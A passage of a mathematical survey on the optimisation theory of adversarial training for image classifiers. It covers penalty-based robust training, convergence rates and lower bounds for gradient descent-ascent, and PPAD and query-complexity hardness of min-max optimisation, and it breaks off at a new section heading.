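The convergence theorems for inexact attacks assume that the loss is strongly concave in δ, which a hard limit on the size of the perturbation does not ensure. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, obtain strong concavity by replacing the limit with a penalty on how far the attacker moves an image.

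### A price on distance

For an image x with label y, the attacker now solves

φ_γ(θ; x, y) = max over δ of [ ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) − (γ/2)‖δ‖² ],

and the learner minimises the average of φ_γ over the training set. The price γ replaces the radius r, and a higher price means smaller perturbations.

Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is Lipschitz with constant L_δδ. The upward curvature of the loss is then at most L_δδ in any direction, and the penalty reduces the curvature by γ in every direction. If γ exceeds L_δδ, the penalised loss is therefore strongly concave in the input with constant μ = γ − L_δδ, even if the loss itself is not concave.

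The drawback is that the attacker becomes weak. Take a loss with slope 1 and curvature 10 at the clean image, so that moving by δ raises it by δ + 5δ². With γ = 20 the attacker maximises δ + 5δ² − 10δ² = δ − 5δ², and the best move is 0.1. The same limit holds for every loss with an input gradient of size 1 and curvature of at most 10. At the best attack, the penalty's pull γδ* equals the gradient of the loss at x + δ*, whose size is at most ‖g‖ + L_δδ‖δ*‖, where g is the gradient at the clean image. Rearranging gives

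‖δ*‖ ≤ ‖g‖ / (γ − L_δδ).

Lowering γ to 11 would allow moves of up to 1 but make the attack harder to compute. The condition number of the penalised problem is (γ + L_δδ)/(γ − L_δδ), which is 3 at γ = 20 and 21 at γ = 11. Sinha and colleagues use 15 ascent steps in their experiments. After 15 steps of size 1/(γ + L_δδ), the distance to the best perturbation is guaranteed to shrink to at most 0.2% of its initial value at γ = 20 and at most 48% at γ = 11, while at γ = 10 there is no guarantee.

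A duality theorem connects the price to a limit. The Wasserstein cost W(P, P₀) is the smallest average cost of turning the distribution P₀ into P by moving examples, where moving an image by δ costs ‖δ‖²/2 and changing a label costs infinitely much. For any budget ρ > 0,

max over P with W(P, P₀) ≤ ρ of E_P[ℓ] = min over γ ≥ 0 of ( γρ + E_P₀[φ_γ] ).

One direction takes a line. By the definition of φ_γ, every moved image satisfies ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ≤ φ_γ(θ; x, y) + γ‖δ‖²/2, and averaging over the images shows that the left side is at most γρ + E_P₀[φ_γ] for every γ. The harder direction is that some γ closes the gap. Since ρ limits only the average cost, the attacker can leave most images alone and move a few a long way. This attacker is at least as strong as one who may move each image by up to r = √(2ρ), so the bound also covers the hard-radius problem:

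Φ(θ) ≤ γr²/2 + average of φ_γ.

The training algorithm resembles ordinary adversarial training without the projection:

1. Draw an example and start from the clean image.
2. Run gradient ascent on the penalised loss until it is within a of its maximum.
3. Hold the perturbation fixed and take a gradient step in θ.

Let F be the expected value of φ_γ, let Δ be its initial gap, and let σ² be the variance of its stochastic gradients. After T updates with a suitable constant step size,

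average over t of E‖∇F(θₜ)‖² ≤ σ√(8MΔ/T) + 2L_θδ²a/(γ − L_δδ),

with M = L_θθ + L_θδL_δθ/(γ − L_δδ). This is the bound of Wang and colleagues in all but constants, with the concavity now proved from smoothness. A price close to L_δδ hurts twice, because it raises both M and the error floor. The floor is cheap to lower when the attack problem is well conditioned. At γ = 20 in the example, six more ascent steps reduce a by a factor of ten.

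Sinha and colleagues also prove a certificate for new data. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t), the worst-case expected loss is at most γρ plus the training average of φ_γ plus a term of order 1/√n, for all θ, ρ and γ at once. The last term grows with the complexity of the model class, and they concede that it may be too large for security-critical use. A more practical version applies the hard-radius inequality directly to a set of test images. It has no statistical term and bounds the average loss on those images under any attack of radius r.

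In the example with slope 1 and curvature 10, the certificate at γ = 20 and r = 0.1 bounds the rise in loss by 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, which is exactly the true rise. At r = 0.3 the bound is 0.95 and the true rise is 0.75, but lowering γ to 13.3 removes the excess. However, φ_γ is never below the clean loss, and γ must exceed L_δδ for the attack to be reliably computable, so the certificate is always above L_δδr²/2. With L_δδ = 10, this lower limit passes ln 2 at r = 0.37, and beyond that radius the certificate cannot rule out that every test image has a successful attack.

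The experiments are consistent with good guarantees for small perturbations. Sinha and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with ELU activations, a smooth substitute for ReLU units. With the penalty γ they chose, the penalised loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. The network kept at least 99% clean accuracy. It withstood PGD attacks better than networks trained on single-step or PGD ℓ2 attacks with a matching budget, but did worse than them against large perturbations. Defending against large perturbations requires a small γ, and the method is then a heuristic like the others.

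### One ascent step per update

Sinha and colleagues nearly solve the attack problem before each weight update. Two-timescale gradient descent ascent (GDA) takes only one ascent step per update, so its attack is always slightly out of date for the current weights. Lin and colleagues prove that the algorithm still converges if the weights change slowly enough.

Under strong concavity the best perturbation δ*(θ) is unique, and an update that moves the weights by s moves δ*(θ) by at most κs. An ascent step of size 1/L closes about 1/κ of the distance between the current perturbation and δ*(θ). The two effects balance when this distance is about κ²s, which makes the error in the learner's gradient about Lκ²s. Since s is the learner's step size times the size of the gradient, the error stays smaller than the gradient only if the learner's step size is below the order of 1/(κ²L).

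The theorem uses a step size of 1/(16(κ + 1)²L) for the weights and 1/L for the perturbation. The perturbation step is about 163,000 times the weight step at κ = 100, and 64 times at κ = 1, the smallest possible value. Lin and colleagues' image experiments used a ratio of 20, so the theorem does not cover them for any κ.

With noisy gradients, the number of gradient evaluations rises from order κ²ε⁻² to κ³ε⁻⁴, and the proof requires batches of 48κσ²/ε² examples. For κ = 100, σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 48 million examples per update. Lin and colleagues note that their argument also works with one example per update, but the bound is then of order κ³ε⁻⁵.

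If the loss is concave but not strongly concave in δ, the best perturbation can jump. For the loss θδ with |δ| ≤ 1, it switches from −1 to 1 as θ rises through zero, and an ascent step of moderate size cannot follow it. The worst-case loss |θ| changes only slightly, so Lin and colleagues track the attack's shortfall in value, Φ(θ) − f(θ, δ), instead of its distance from the best perturbation. This requires much smaller weight steps, of order ε⁴, and the number of gradient evaluations becomes of order ε⁻⁶ with exact gradients and ε⁻⁸ with noisy ones.

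Φ can also have kinks in this case, so the target is a small gradient of its Moreau envelope with λ = 1/(2L), which is the minimum over w of Φ(w) + L‖w − θ‖². For every fixed δ, adding (L/2)‖θ‖² to the loss makes it convex in θ. A maximum of convex functions is convex, so Φ plus the same term is also convex, which makes Φ weakly convex. The quadratic in the envelope is twice as strong as convexity requires, so the minimiser θ̂ is unique. The gradient of the envelope at θ is 2L(θ − θ̂). Because θ̂ is a minimiser, this vector is also a generalised gradient of Φ at θ̂. If the envelope's gradient is small, θ is therefore close to θ̂, and θ̂ is nearly stationary for Φ.

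### Lower bounds and the best methods

There is a third class between strongly concave and arbitrary attack problems. The loss satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition in δ if

½‖∇δf(θ, δ)‖² ≥ μ(Φ(θ) − f(θ, δ)) for all δ.

Every strongly concave function satisfies the condition, and so do some functions that are not concave, such as −δ² − 3 sin²δ, which curves upwards in places but is flat only at its maximum. The condition rules out any flat point that is not a global maximum, so the loss (δθ)² fails it at δ = 0, where the loss is flat but not at its maximum.

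The table gives the number of gradient queries, up to logarithmic factors, needed to make Φ (or, in the concave rows, its Moreau envelope) ε-stationary. The numbers in brackets are for κ = 100 and ε = 0.01, with all other constants set to one.

| Attack problem | Gradients | Lower bound | Best method | Two-timescale GDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly concave | exact | √κ ε⁻² (10⁵) | √κ ε⁻² (10⁵) | κ² ε⁻² (10⁸) |
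| Strongly concave | noisy | κ ε⁻⁴ (10¹⁰) | κ ε⁻⁴ (10¹⁰) | κ³ ε⁻⁴ (10¹⁴) |
| Concave | exact | ε⁻³ (10⁶) | ε⁻³ (10⁶) | ε⁻⁶ (10¹²) |
| Concave | noisy | ε⁻⁶ (10¹²) | ε⁻⁶ (10¹²) | ε⁻⁸ (10¹⁶) |
| PL | exact | κ ε⁻² (10⁶) | κ ε⁻² (10⁶) | κ² ε⁻² (10⁸) |
| PL | noisy | κ ε⁻⁴ (10¹⁰) | κ² ε⁻⁴ (10¹²) | κ⁴ ε⁻⁴ (10¹⁶) |

Training on CIFAR-10 for 120 passes over its 50,000 training images, with ten attack steps and one weight gradient per image, takes 66 million single-image gradients. At these values, the best method for noisy, strongly concave problems would need 150 times as many, and plain GDA 1.5 million times as many. The comparison is loose because the constants are arbitrary, but nobody trains to anything near the accuracy these theorems would guarantee.

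GDA needs about κ²/ε² updates. Descending on the worst-case loss Φ takes about κ/ε² updates because Φ can be κ times as curved as f, and tracking the maximizing δ as θ changes adds another factor of κ. The faster methods avoid the first factor of κ by adding L‖θ − z‖² to the loss, where z is a fixed centre. The resulting problem is strongly convex in θ and strongly concave in δ, so an accelerated solver (one that uses momentum) needs only about √κ steps to solve it. The method then moves z to the solution and repeats. While the slope of the Moreau envelope of Φ exceeds ε, each move lowers the envelope by at least the order of ε²/L, so about LΔ/ε² moves suffice.

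Running a solver inside a loop is awkward in practice, so several groups have looked for methods that update everything at once. In *A Single-Loop Smoothed Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm for Nonconvex-Concave Min-Max Problems*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2020) make the centre a running average of the weights. Each round takes one descent step and one ascent step, then moves the centre slightly towards the new weights. The pull towards the centre damps the oscillation that GDA shows on losses such as θδ. Their general bound, for first-order Nash pairs, is of order ε⁻⁴.

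Zhang, Xu and So (2026), in *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity*, reach the rates √κ ε⁻² and ε⁻³ without an inner solver. Their method combines a moving centre with extragradient steps, which compute the gradient at a trial point and use it for the actual update. Each round uses at most three gradient evaluations. Moving the centre shifts the solution that θ and δ track, which adds tracking error, but it also lowers the regularised worst-case loss. The proof uses this decrease to offset the added error.

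### Two targets with different costs

For concave attack problems, the cost depends on whether the goal is a stationary point of Φ or a first-order Nash pair (a game-stationary point). Pan, Zheng and Li (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic First-Order Oracle Complexity for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, prove that the optimal counts are of order

L²DΔ/ε³ for a stationary point of Φ, and L^(3/2)D^(1/2)Δ/ε^(5/2) for a game-stationary point,

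where D is the diameter of the perturbation set. With all constants set to one and ε = 0.01, these are a million and a hundred thousand.

Both exponents come from subtracting (μ/2)‖δ‖² from the loss, which makes it strongly concave in δ with κ = L/μ, and then applying the √κ ε⁻² method. A larger μ reduces κ and so improves the bound, but μ must be small enough that a solution to the modified problem still solves the original to the required accuracy.

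- For a game-stationary point, the extra term changes the attacker's gradient by at most μD. This is tolerable up to ε, so μ = ε/D and √κ = √(LD/ε).
- For a stationary point of Φ, the extra term changes Φ by at most μD²/2. An error of size ε²/L in Φ can already change the slope of the envelope by about ε, so μ has to be of order ε²/(LD²), which gives √κ = LD/ε.

Multiplying each √κ by LΔ/ε² gives the two counts. With noisy gradients, the second choice of μ also makes κε⁻⁴ become the ε⁻⁶ shown in the table.

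Reaching stationarity for Φ through game stationarity takes more computation than targeting it directly. Lin and colleagues' conversion requires a pair to be game-stationary to a tolerance of order ε² for its weights to be stationary for Φ to order ε. Substituting ε² for ε in the lower count for game stationarity gives ε⁻⁵, far more than the ε⁻³ of the direct approach.

The full lower bound of Pan and colleagues for finding stationary points of Φ is of order (LΔ/ε²)(1 + LD/ε), so it depends on the perturbation radius as well as the accuracy. If D is below ε/L, the second factor is less than 2 and the bound has the same order as for ordinary nonconvex minimisation. For a CIFAR-10 perturbation set with r = 8/255, D is about 3.5, which makes the second factor about 350 at ε = 0.01 and L = 1.

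The convergence rates of the earlier nested methods included factors of log(1/ε) because these methods solved each inner problem to an accuracy that depended on ε. The Tracked-FOAM algorithm of Pan and colleagues removes these factors by passing the solver's whole internal state, including its momentum, from one inner problem to the next, so that each solve only has to reduce the error by a fixed fraction.

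### Zero-chains

A lower bound has to hold for algorithms that nobody has invented yet. The usual proof constructs a function whose coordinates come to light one at a time. Consider

h(u) = ½(u₁ − 1)² + ½(u₂ − u₁)² + … + ½(u_T − u_{T−1})².

At u = 0 the gradient is (−1, 0, …, 0), so a method that moves only along gradients it has already computed can change only u₁ in its first step. Once u₁ is nonzero, the gradient in u₂ becomes nonzero, and the same pattern continues through the later coordinates. Each query therefore lets the method change at most one new coordinate. A function with this property is called a zero-chain. An algorithm is zero-respecting if it leaves every coordinate at zero until some gradient it has computed has a nonzero entry there. GDA started from zero is zero-respecting, whatever its step sizes.

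The minimum of h is at u = (1, …, 1), so reaching it takes at least T queries. But the gradient of h can become small sooner, and an ε-stationary point only requires a small gradient. Carmon and colleagues therefore designed a nonconvex chain whose gradient stays large as long as the last coordinate is zero. After rescaling to smoothness L, initial gap Δ and target ε, the chain has about LΔ/ε² coordinates, which is ten thousand at the table's values. So even ordinary nonconvex minimisation needs order ε⁻² queries.

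*Lower Bounds for Nonconvex–PŁ Minimax Optimization* (Pan and Li, 2026) adapts the chain to min-max problems by inserting N of the attacker's perturbation coordinates, themselves linked in a chain, between each weight and the next. The gradient with respect to the next weight stays at zero until the algorithm has gone through all N coordinates. Maximising over δ eliminates the inserted chains, so Φ is again a chain of the original kind, and its slope stays large until the algorithm reaches the end of that chain. The algorithm therefore needs about N·LΔ/ε² queries in total.

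The class of attack problems limits the chain length N. A chain of squared differences like h has a direction with curvature of only about 1/N², so a strongly concave problem with condition number κ allows a chain of length √κ. Pan and Li construct a PL chain whose constant μ shrinks only as 1/N, which allows length κ. For problems that are concave but not strongly concave, the limit is about LD/ε, since a longer chain would push the best perturbation out of its bounded set. At the table's values, the three lengths are 10, 100 and 100. Multiplying each by ten thousand links gives the lower bounds in the three rows for exact gradients.

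An algorithm could try to get around the bound by moving along every coordinate at once. For deterministic algorithms, the proof prevents this by rotating the function. The algorithm's queries are predictable from the replies it receives, so one can choose a rotation that makes each query miss the directions not yet revealed. Pan and Li extend their bounds to all deterministic first-order methods in this way, as do Pan and colleagues. PGD with random starts is neither deterministic nor zero-respecting, so strictly speaking these theorems don't cover it.

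For noisy gradients, the oracle reveals the next coordinate only with a small probability p and scales it up by 1/p when it does, so the estimate is right on average. Each link then takes about 1/p queries. The variance is roughly the squared size of the hidden gradient entry divided by p. With entries of size ε and variance limited to σ², p can be as small as ε²/σ², which gives the additional factor of ε⁻².

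Zhang, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Stochastic Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization*, use this idea to raise the lower bound from κ^(1/3)ε⁻⁴ to κε⁻⁴, which matches the rate of the existing method SAPD+. They place the hard function in the attacker's variable and tie it to the weights with a quadratic term, so a nearly stationary point for the learner also gives a nearly stationary point of the hard function. Only the gradient in δ is noisy. The paper also treats a more favourable oracle, which can evaluate the same random example at two points and returns gradients that are smooth on average. The optimal count then falls to κ^(3/2)ε⁻³ for small ε, or 10⁹ at the table's values.

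The concave case stayed open longer. Although every strongly concave problem is also concave, letting μ shrink to zero in the known lower bounds does not settle it. As μ shrinks, the best perturbation in the hard example moves outside any set of fixed diameter. Restricting perturbations to such a set changes Φ and may destroy the large slope that the proof relies on, and shrinking the whole example to fit weakens the bound. Wu, Gu and Yang (2026) explain this problem in *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* and build a chain that keeps the best perturbation inside the set. For zero-respecting algorithms, this gives lower bounds of ε⁻³ with exact gradients and ε⁻⁶ with noisy ones.

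The ε^(−5/2) bound for game-stationary points needed a different construction, because the algorithm may return any perturbation alongside the weights. At the boundary of the perturbation set, the constraint can cancel part of the attacker's gradient and make a bad pair of weights and perturbation look stationary. Pan and colleagues proved the bound for all deterministic methods, and Zhang, Xu and So proved it for zero-respecting methods with projections.

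### What the PL condition costs

Momentum reduces the number of ascent steps on a strongly concave problem from order κ to order √κ. PL problems are harder because momentum can't improve the order for this wider class, where plain gradient ascent is already optimal up to constants. Pan and Li show that this difference persists in min-max problems. Their κε⁻² lower bound matches the upper bound that Yang and colleagues proved in 2022 for a smoothed form of GDA. With noisy gradients, the best upper bound for PL problems is κ²ε⁻⁴, but the strongly concave examples give a lower bound of only κε⁻⁴, which leaves a gap of a factor of κ.

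Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, proves that plain stochastic GDA cannot match the smoothed version if the ratio of the two step sizes is fixed and the steps never grow. Under these conditions, its best achievable complexity is of order κ²ε⁻² + κ⁴ε⁻⁴. Smoothing reduces this to κε⁻² + κ²ε⁻⁴, which is about ten thousand times less at κ = 100 and ε = 0.01.

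The proof shows that no ratio ρ of the attacker's step size to the learner's works well. If ρ is of smaller order than κ², there are problems on which GDA never approaches a stationary point, even with exact gradients. If ρ is of order κ² or larger, the learner's small steps slow convergence. To show this, Ha builds a loss with a long region of constant slope G. A weight step of size 1/(ρL) lowers the loss there by G²/(ρL), so T steps use up only TG²/(ρL) of the available gap Δ. The slope can therefore be about √(ρLΔ/T) without the weights leaving the region during the run, which forces T to be at least of order ρLΔ/ε². In a second function, noise in the attacker's steps causes lasting errors in the weights, which accounts for the κ⁴ε⁻⁴.

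Ha's result concerns the PL class as a whole, so it does not settle whether GDA needs a κ² dependence under strong concavity. Both PL results also assume δ is unconstrained, whereas a hard-radius attack restricts it to a ball.

### Which attack problems are concave

In some robust training problems, the attack problem is concave by construction. Suppose the attacker chooses among m fixed ways of perturbing the data, with average losses f₁(θ), …, f_m(θ), and may mix them with weights p₁, …, p_m that sum to one. The attacker's objective Σpᵢfᵢ(θ) is linear in p, and hence concave, for any network. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues prove an ε⁻² bound for this case under additional regularity conditions and apply the method to robust training on MNIST. This bound is consistent with the slower optimal rates because its constant depends on the particular functions fᵢ, while a lower bound may use a different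 function for each ε. However, the training objective includes only the m chosen perturbations.

The penalised attack on a smooth network is also concave when γ is large enough. With a hard radius, the attack problem is much less likely to be concave. It is not concave for ReLU networks with cross-entropy loss, because the loss is convex in δ on each linear region. Concavity is also difficult to obtain for smooth networks.

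With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the log-odds the model gives the correct label. An image whose correct label gets probability 0.999 has m = 6.9 and a loss of 0.001. An attack that brings m down to zero raises the loss to 0.69. A concave function never rises above its tangent, and the tangent at the clean image has a slope of only −0.001 in m. If m fell at a steady rate along the attack path, a concave loss could therefore reach at most 0.008. For a concave loss to reach 0.69, m would have to fall about a hundred times faster at the start of the path than on average. An undefended network can lose all its accuracy at r = 8/255, as the CIFAR-10 network that Wang and colleagues attacked did. Such a network has a path to misclassification from every image it had classified correctly, including those it classified with high confidence.

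The same calculation shows a weakness of the penalty. Suppose m is linear in δ with a gradient of size b. The curvature of the loss is then at most b²/4. At γ = b²/2, twice that bound, the attacker moves this confident image by at most 0.004/b, but the decision boundary is 6.9/b away, about 1,700 times as far. Training with such a large penalty mostly perturbs images that the model is already unsure about. The logistic loss of a linear classifier isn't concave in δ either, but its worst attack has a formula, so these rates aren't needed there.

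The assumptions about the weights can fail too. The Moreau-envelope results need weak convexity, which allows kinks that point down, as in |θ|, but not up, as in −|θ|. Shi and Luo (2026), in *Nonsmooth Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, point out that ReLU networks can violate this condition. They prove convergence without it for algorithms that only evaluate the loss, using a weaker notion of stationarity that averages gradients over a small neighbourhood. When the attack problem is merely concave, their bound for Φ contains the number of weights raised to the power 11/2, which is a factor of 10³³ for a network with a million weights.

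Smooth activations avoid the kinks, but the constant L may still be very large or infinite. Gao and Liu (2026), in *An Efficient Stochastic First-Order Algorithm for Nonconvex–Strongly Concave Minimax Optimization*, allow the curvature to grow with the size of the gradient and keep the ε⁻⁴ rate up to logarithmic factors. They still assume strong concavity in δ. That assumption can be relaxed only to a limited extent, because in the general nonconcave case it is NP-hard even to decide whether an approximate min-max point exists.

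## Hardness proofs when neither side is convex nor concave

With short enough steps, gradient descent on a smooth loss cannot cycle, because each step lowers the loss. The order ε⁻² bound for minimisation depends on this decrease. Gradient descent-ascent (GDA) has no such steadily decreasing quantity, and it spirals away from the solution even on the loss θδ. With simultaneous steps of size 0.1, the distance from the solution doubles about every 139 steps. Smaller steps slow the spiral but do not stop it.

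The cycle is easiest to see if each player may choose only −1 or 1. At θ = δ = 1 the loss is 1. The learner switches to θ = −1, which lowers the loss to −1. The attacker switches to δ = −1, which raises it back to 1. The learner then returns to θ = 1 and the attacker to δ = 1. Each of these four moves helped the player who made it, yet the pair is back where it started. If both players were minimising the same loss, every such move would lower it, so no sequence of moves could return to its start.

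Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) also conclude in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* that when both players minimise, the current loss shows how far they have moved along a path of improving moves. In a min-max problem, the same few values can recur along the whole path, so a function can contain a very long path that looks the same throughout.

Cycling on the loss θδ shows only that one algorithm fails. The loss is convex in θ and concave in δ, so extragradient steps solve it quickly. Showing that every algorithm fails on some loss requires a different kind of proof.

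The target in most of these proofs is a first-order Nash pair with accuracy ε, which is a pair (θ, δ) with

⟨∇θf, θ′ − θ⟩ ≥ −ε  and  ⟨∇δf, δ′ − δ⟩ ≤ ε  for all permitted θ′ and δ′.

Such a pair exists by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem: any continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself has a fixed point. One round of projected GDA is such a map, and its fixed points are exact Nash pairs. The theorem gives no method for finding one.

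### PPAD and CLS

A first-order Nash pair always exists, whereas NP-hardness usually concerns questions whose answer may be no. Complexity theorists therefore compare the search for a pair with a problem called End-of-the-Line. It involves a directed graph with 2ⁿ vertices, each named by a string of n bits and each with at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the graph consists of separate paths, cycles and isolated vertices. Two small circuits compute the successor and the predecessor of any vertex. Given a vertex where a path starts, the task is to find another endpoint, of that path or any other.

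A solution must exist, because the path has to end somewhere. But following it to the end can take almost 2ⁿ steps. For n = 100, that would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. No known method takes polynomial time on every such graph.

PPAD is the class of search problems that reduce to End-of-the-Line in polynomial time. A problem is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD reduces to it, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Finding an approximate Brouwer fixed point and finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game are both PPAD-complete.

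CLS is believed to be a smaller class. Its graphs have a third circuit that assigns each vertex an integer, called the potential, which rises along each arrow. The potential rules out cycles and measures progress along the path, though the path can still be exponentially long. Fearnley and colleagues proved in 2021 that finding a fixed point of gradient descent is CLS-complete. Their result applies when the accuracy is exponentially small, such as ε = 2⁻ᵈ in dimension d. For ε = 1/d, gradient descent finds one in polynomial time.

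Both kinds of hardness are conditional, because nobody has proved that PPAD or CLS contains a problem that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve.

### Constraints that link the players

Daskalakis and colleagues gave the first hardness proof of this kind, showing that the problem is PPAD-complete when a constraint links the two players, so that one player's available moves depend on the other's position. This holds even when 1/ε and the Lipschitz and smoothness constants are polynomial in d, so no algorithm can solve the problem in time polynomial in d and 1/ε unless PPAD equals P.

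Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*, found a much simpler proof, which shows what the constraint contributes. They start from a variational inequality. Given a function F that assigns a vector to each point of a box, the task is to find a point z with

⟨F(z), z′ − z⟩ ≥ 0 for every z′ in the box.

This is PPAD-hard to solve approximately even for F(z) = Dz + c, with D a matrix and c a vector. Now let one player choose x to minimise, and the other choose y to maximise, the function

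f(x, y) = ⟨F(x), x − y⟩,

under the constraint that x and y stay very close together. The gradients are

∇ₓf = F(x) + J(x)ᵀ(x − y)  and  −∇ᵧf = F(x),

where J is the matrix of derivatives of F. The constraint makes the term with J negligible, so each player's gradient is nearly a copy of F, and a first-order Nash pair solves the inequality.

For linear F, this function is linear in y, and so concave in y. Nonconvex-concave problems take only polynomially many gradient steps when no constraint links the players, so the hardness here comes from the constraint. In adversarial training, the permitted perturbations don't depend on the weights, so these theorems left the complexity of that problem open.

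### The February 2026 reduction

Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) closed that gap in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*. They prove PPAD-hardness when each player chooses freely from a hypercube, again with 1/ε and the loss function's constants polynomial in d. The attacker's ℓ∞ ball is a hypercube, so the constraints match those of adversarial training if the weights also have fixed upper and lower limits. Daskalakis and colleagues had already shown that the problem is in PPAD, so it is PPAD-complete. Bernasconi and Castiglioni describe GDA as "a pure fixed-point problem without a potential function", in contrast to gradient descent.

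Without the constraint, x − y can be large, and the term J(x)ᵀ(x − y) can make the copy of F inaccurate. Rewarding one player for closeness does not help directly, because the game is zero-sum and the other player is then rewarded for distance. The reduction instead lets the distance vary and uses it to store information.

The information is a solution to Pure-Circuit, a PPAD-complete problem about a circuit with loops. Each node takes the value 0, 1 or "undetermined". A NOR gate must output 1 if both inputs are 0, and 0 if either input is 1. A PURIFY gate copies an input of 0 or 1 to two outputs, and if the input is undetermined, at least one output must still be 0 or 1. Because of the loops, one can't compute the values in order. For example, suppose PURIFY sends u to v and w, and NOR sends v and w back to u. Then u = 1 forces v = w = 1 and hence u = 0, while u = 0 forces v = w = 0 and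 hence u = 1. So u must be undetermined, which requires one of v and w to be 0 and the other to be undetermined.

*The encoding.* For each node q, the minimiser has a block of variables x^q and the maximiser a block y^q. The node counts as 1 if the squared distance ‖x^q − y^q‖² is at least 3m + 1, as 0 if it is at most 3m, and as undetermined in between. Here m is the dimension of a linear variational inequality that the proof uses later. Each block consists of N copies of m variables, written xᵢ^q and yᵢ^q, and the objective is

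f = Σ_q s_q H_q + Σ_q Σᵢ Mᵢ ‖xᵢ^q − yᵢ^q‖².

The factor s_q is a smooth function of the distances at the inputs of q's gate, and it equals the value the gate assigns to q. H_q depends only on q's own variables. When s_q = 1, H_q must drive the players apart.

*The copies.* The distance at q also enters every gate that takes q as an input. Differentiating those gates adds a multiple of 2Δ_q(xᵢ^q − yᵢ^q) to the players' gradients, where the number Δ_q depends on the rest of the circuit. This interference could outweigh H_q. The last sum in f adds a term of the same form with Mᵢ in place of Δ_q, so the combined coefficient for copy i is Mᵢ + Δ_q. The numbers Mᵢ are evenly spaced from large negative to large positive values and serve as guesses for −Δ_q. In copies where the guess is close, the interference nearly cancels.

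The grid must be wide enough to contain −Δ_q, even though adding copies can also increase Δ_q. If Mᵢ + Δ_q is large and positive, the minimiser gains by closing the gap on copy i. If it is large and negative, the maximiser gains by closing it. At a first-order Nash pair the gap is therefore at most of order 1/|Mᵢ + Δ_q|, apart from a small term that depends on ε. Over an evenly spaced grid these bounds sum to order log N, as in a harmonic series, and Δ_q is at most a multiple of such sums. The width of the grid grows in proportion to N, so the grid contains −Δ_q when N is large enough.

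*The hidden problem.* It remains to choose H_q so that it drives the players apart on the well-guessed copies. No function that is zero whenever x = y can do this in all cases, because Brouwer's theorem guarantees it a Nash pair with x = y. Bernasconi and Castiglioni make that pair hard to find instead. They set

H_q = Σᵢ ⟨Dxᵢ^q + c, xᵢ^q − yᵢ^q⟩,

up to a sign that depends on which player minimises. Suppose s_q = 1 but the players stay close on a well-guessed copy. Then xᵢ^q solves the linear variational inequality given by D and c. If this never happens, the gaps on the well-guessed copies add up to more than 3m + 1, so the node reads 1 as it should. Every Nash pair therefore solves either the circuit or the inequality. Both encode the same End-of-the-Line instance, and a solution to either one reveals an endpoint.

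### An exponential query bound

PPAD-hardness would mean little if PPAD turned out to equal P. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound that does not assume the two differ. Any algorithm that can only query the loss's value and gradient at points it chooses needs a number of queries exponential in some power of d, even when ε is only polynomially small in d. The bound covers GDA with any step sizes, momentum or averaging, and it holds even with unlimited computation between queries. By contrast, minimising a single smooth function to the same kind of accuracy takes order ε⁻² queries.

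The February reduction could not give a lower bound on queries. Pure-Circuit contains no unknown function, so an algorithm with unlimited computing power could solve it without any queries. The new proof adds a gate that evaluates an unknown Boolean function and has to be correct only when all its inputs are 0 or 1. Solving a circuit with V nodes then takes a number of queries exponential in V^(1/3). This follows by reduction from the Brouwer fixed-point problem, for which Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved a query bound in 1989. The new proof also replaces the linear inequality with a smooth Brouwer problem, because the inequality contains no unknown function either.

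This theorem implies that the near-ε⁻² rate for first-order Nash pairs in *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* cannot hold for all smooth losses on a hypercube with constants polynomial in d. The rate must depend on an assumption that excludes the hard functions, or on a constant that can be exponentially large.

### Quadratic objectives

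The functions in these proofs are complicated, but quadratic objectives are hard too, as two groups showed independently in June 2026. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, prove PPAD-hardness for quadratic polynomials that have no squared variables and in which each variable appears in at most three terms. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, also prove PPAD-completeness for quadratic objectives, again at polynomially small accuracy.

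Their paper starts from games between two teams whose members share a goal but cannot coordinate perfectly. With one player on each side, linear programming finds an equilibrium in polynomial time. Finding one is CLS-complete when several players face one, and already PPAD-complete when two face two. The objective is linear in each player's own strategy, but a team's payoff contains products of its members' strategies, which are neither convex nor concave.

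Both groups first build a hard polynomial of degree three and then lower its degree. Anagnostides and colleagues use tangents. On the interval from 0 to 1, the curve x³ lies above its tangents

T_p(x) = p³ + 3p²(x − p),

and the highest tangent at x touches the curve at a point p close to x. One can therefore replace x³ by Σ_p ζ_p T_p(x), where p runs over a fine grid and the maximiser chooses nonnegative weights ζ_p that sum to one. This expression has degree two. At a Nash pair the maximiser puts nearly all the weight on the best tangents, so the slope in x is close to 3x². With a grid spacing of 0.1 and x = 0.52, the best tangent is the one at p = 0.5, whose slope is 0.75, while the true slope is 0.81. A finer grid reduces the error.

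Degree two is the lowest degree at which hardness can occur, since linear objectives are easy. The results make it implausible that smoothness or algebraic simplicity alone could make adversarial training tractable, but they don't construct a neural network whose loss is hard to optimize.

### One variable per player

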